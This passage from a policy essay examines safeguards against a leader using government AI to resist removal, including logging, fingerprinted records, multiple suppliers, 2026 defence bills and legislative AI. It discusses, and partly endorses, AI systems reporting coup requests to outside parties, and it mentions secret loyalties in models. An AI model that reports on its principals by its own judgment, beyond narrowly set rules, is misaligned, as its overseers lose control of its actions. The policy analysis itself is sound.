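If a handover requires *k* of *n* keys, a leader can block it by controlling *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders. No choice of *k* makes it hard both to block a legitimate handover and to force an illegitimate one, and a leader who has captured every branch of government will hold every key anyway. Requiring several keys for every military order would also be dangerously slow in a war. Requiring them only to change who is in charge would cause much less delay.

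Forethought also recommends developing military AI with systems from several independent companies, so that one company's secret loyalty can't spread through the whole force. But having several suppliers also lets a president choose the most compliant one, which can reward companies for obedience. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the department began moving to other suppliers. Minimum terms set by law for all suppliers would reduce this problem.

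### Logs, court orders and reports of abuse

Legislators investigating a leader's use of AI would need to know what people had asked it to do. One request to analyse a senator's travel might look harmless, but 50 in the week before a vote would not. Forethought therefore recommends logging how the AI is used and reviewing the logs for patterns, alongside information about each user's job. For high-stakes uses, it recommends sharing information with legislators from all the major parties.

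The leader's staff might edit the logs before the legislature sees them. One defence is to take a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store copies of the fingerprint outside the executive. Forethought suggests this method for checking whether someone has tampered with a model, and it would work for logs too. A legislature that received the day's fingerprints every evening could later prove that a record had changed. But it couldn't use them to recover a deleted record or see what staff had done on another system.

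People would also be tempted to leak logs full of military or personal secrets. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an AI auditor could check the executive's AI without revealing sensitive information. They also ask whether government AI could send live updates to chosen committees and comply automatically with congressional subpoenas and court orders.

Automatic compliance with demands for documents would prevent a common form of obstruction, delaying until the dispute no longer matters. But an AI agent that released documents immediately could expose an innocent person or a legitimate secret before a judge had considered the objection. It might also obey a forged order. A safer design would preserve the documents automatically and release them only after a court had heard both sides, though this would fail if the leader controlled the court.

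AI systems might also report abuse themselves. Forethought wants them to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether they could report to Congress in suitable cases. The weakness is false alarms. If government AI agents carried out a million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, investigators would receive 100 false reports every day. A leader could also hide a real report by provoking thousands of false ones. AI systems should therefore probably report only a few flagrant acts, such as locating legislators for arrest, and leave ordinary wrongdoing for people to report. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI could help human whistleblowers by giving them an anonymous, untraceable way to reach watchdogs.

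### Legal mandates and human posts

A legal duty to use law-following AI would apply to every supplier, including those willing to sell AI that obeys illegal orders. Forethought observes that laws are harder to adopt than company policies but also harder to remove. Enforcement is the weakest point, because the executive would normally have to enforce the law against itself. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether people should be able to sue for damages when the federal government uses AI to violate their rights. Such lawsuits wouldn't depend on a president's cooperation, but most would end long after a removal vote, and victims of secret surveillance might never learn they had a case.

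Governments could also keep people in posts where a refusal has mattered or could matter. The attempted removals and self-coups of recent decades suggest that these include the posts responsible for controlling airspace, making arrests, guarding legislatures and residences, paying judges and legislators, counting votes, and administering the AI itself. This would cost little compared with keeping humans in every office.

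O'Keefe and colleagues ask when a human in the loop is a valuable safeguard. A person who approves 500 machine decisions a day will refuse very few, as the Dutch benefits scandal suggests. Human reviewers need real authority, enough time to question an order and protection from dismissal, or the leader will fill their posts with loyalists.

### Laws and bills by December 2026

American lawmakers have concentrated on weapons and surveillance, and none of their main proposals directly addresses a disputed removal. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon prompted these proposals, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026), which reported that Senator Adam Schiff was considering using the annual defence bill to advance legislation.

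That bill has gone furthest. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Congress was still working on it in early December. The Senate committee's version, described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require military AI to allow human supervision, shutdown and manual control, and to keep records of how it selected targets. It would also require the Pentagon to track failures and near misses, and would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

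Records of target selection could help a later investigation. But commanders would hold the shut-off switches, which would restrain a president only if those commanders were willing to disobey. The committee's text also requires systems to comply with international law, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. The passage that the Arms Control Association quotes doesn't mention the Constitution or domestic statutes, which would matter most in a self-coup. The military must obey those laws anyway, but the passage doesn't require designers to make the systems comply with them.

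Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't clearly define them. The Senate text would turn the policy's review process into law, so a later president couldn't cancel it alone. But the office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Three other proposals come closer to protecting the people who decide a removal.

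- Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban AI from spying on Americans and require people to authorise lethal strikes by autonomous weapons, according to Senator Slotkin's office. Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says nuclear launch decisions should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief". That is a limit on machines, and it leaves the president's own power untouched.
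- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would stop AI from tracking or analysing people in the United States, except for cybersecurity and the protection of forces, and from replacing accountable human decisions, Senator Gillibrand's office explains. The second exception could become a loophole if a president called protesters a threat to troops. Senior Pentagon officials would have to approve some "high-consequence" actions, but a president chooses those officials. No other lawmakers had joined the bill when Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported it. Responsible Statecraft quotes a commentator who called it misleading to suggest that the bill would "prohibit" the military's use of AI.
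- A further bill would protect people who report misuse of AI and give them anonymous channels, according to MeriTalk. Its limits would also cover the Pentagon's support for other federal agencies, so a president couldn't avoid them just by having a civilian agency ask for help.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a bipartisan bill introduced in October would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. That could give officials more information about the models in use, but a secretary loyal to the president would write the rules.

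Procurement rules can shape models faster than statutes can. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A president could similarly order agencies to buy only law-following AI, but the next president could quickly revoke that order. The European Union's AI Act, a statute, requires logs and human oversight for many high-risk systems. However, it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a leader resisting removal would want those systems most.

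### AI for legislatures and courts

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI favours the executive by default, because a president can direct a single effort while Congress is divided by design and by party. They ask whether the other branches, especially the courts, need better AI to keep up. Such AI could help Congress negotiate and draft a law quickly when an abuse is discovered, or help judges deal with government action that moves too fast for ordinary hearings.

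Legislatures and courts already have some AI tools. In September 2025, the US House announced a plan to offer Microsoft's Copilot assistant to up to 6,000 staff. Brazil's Supreme Court introduced a system in December 2024 that drafts summaries of cases. For reading documents and writing memos, a legislature can buy much the same models as a president. The gap in data and access is harder to close. Without logs, a committee can't use even an excellent model to find out what a president's agents did, and buying a commercial assistant doesn't give the committee the right to inspect those logs.

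Courts also have reason to be cautious. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors after their staff had used AI to help prepare them. An invented precedent in a removal decision would help the leader discredit it. Separate suppliers and servers would also matter, because if a legislature relied on the executive's systems, the executive could lock it out or monitor it in the week of the vote.

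In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on new technology. It could rebuild that expertise before relying on AI as a substitute. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress's auditor and the inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, have the skills and powers to oversee government AI. The inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal, as Trump showed when he dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

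### Why the timing matters

Most changes to government AI need the leader's cooperation. An American president can veto a bill, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Removing a president by impeachment takes two-thirds of the Senate but only a simple majority of the House. A Congress with enough votes to impose safeguards on an unwilling president could therefore already remove that president. It is too late to rely on legislation once a leader plans to resist removal.

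Attaching a safeguard to a must-pass defence bill improves its odds of becoming law, because a veto would put unrelated military programmes at risk. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the 2021 defence bill by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But that bill had broad support for other reasons, and if it had included a safeguard aimed at the president, lawmakers might have dropped the safeguard before the bill reached a vote.

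Some measures do not need the president's signature. Legislatures can usually change their own procedures, train their staff and prepare an alternative place to meet. Courts can make rules for checking digital evidence. Many constitutional amendments can also be passed without the president, although they need large majorities and sometimes a referendum. Even so, legislators may not want a rule that threatens their own leader.

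Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards. It still favours adopting them early, partly because some would-be autocrats act only when they see an easy chance. Changing a settled rule also draws attention and forces other powerful people to take a position. This offers less protection against a leader who takes power gradually, because each change can look routine.

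Early on, nobody knows whom a safeguard will restrain, so supporters of the current leader have a reason to want protection from the next one. Lawmakers can strengthen that reason by delaying when the safeguard takes effect. South Korea's constitution has a similar rule for changes that would benefit a president. An amendment that lengthens the president's term or permits re-election doesn't apply to the president in office when it was proposed. A new removal rule or a limit on government AI could likewise start with the next president. The current president would have less to lose by accepting it, but the country would not have the safeguard for the rest of that president's term.
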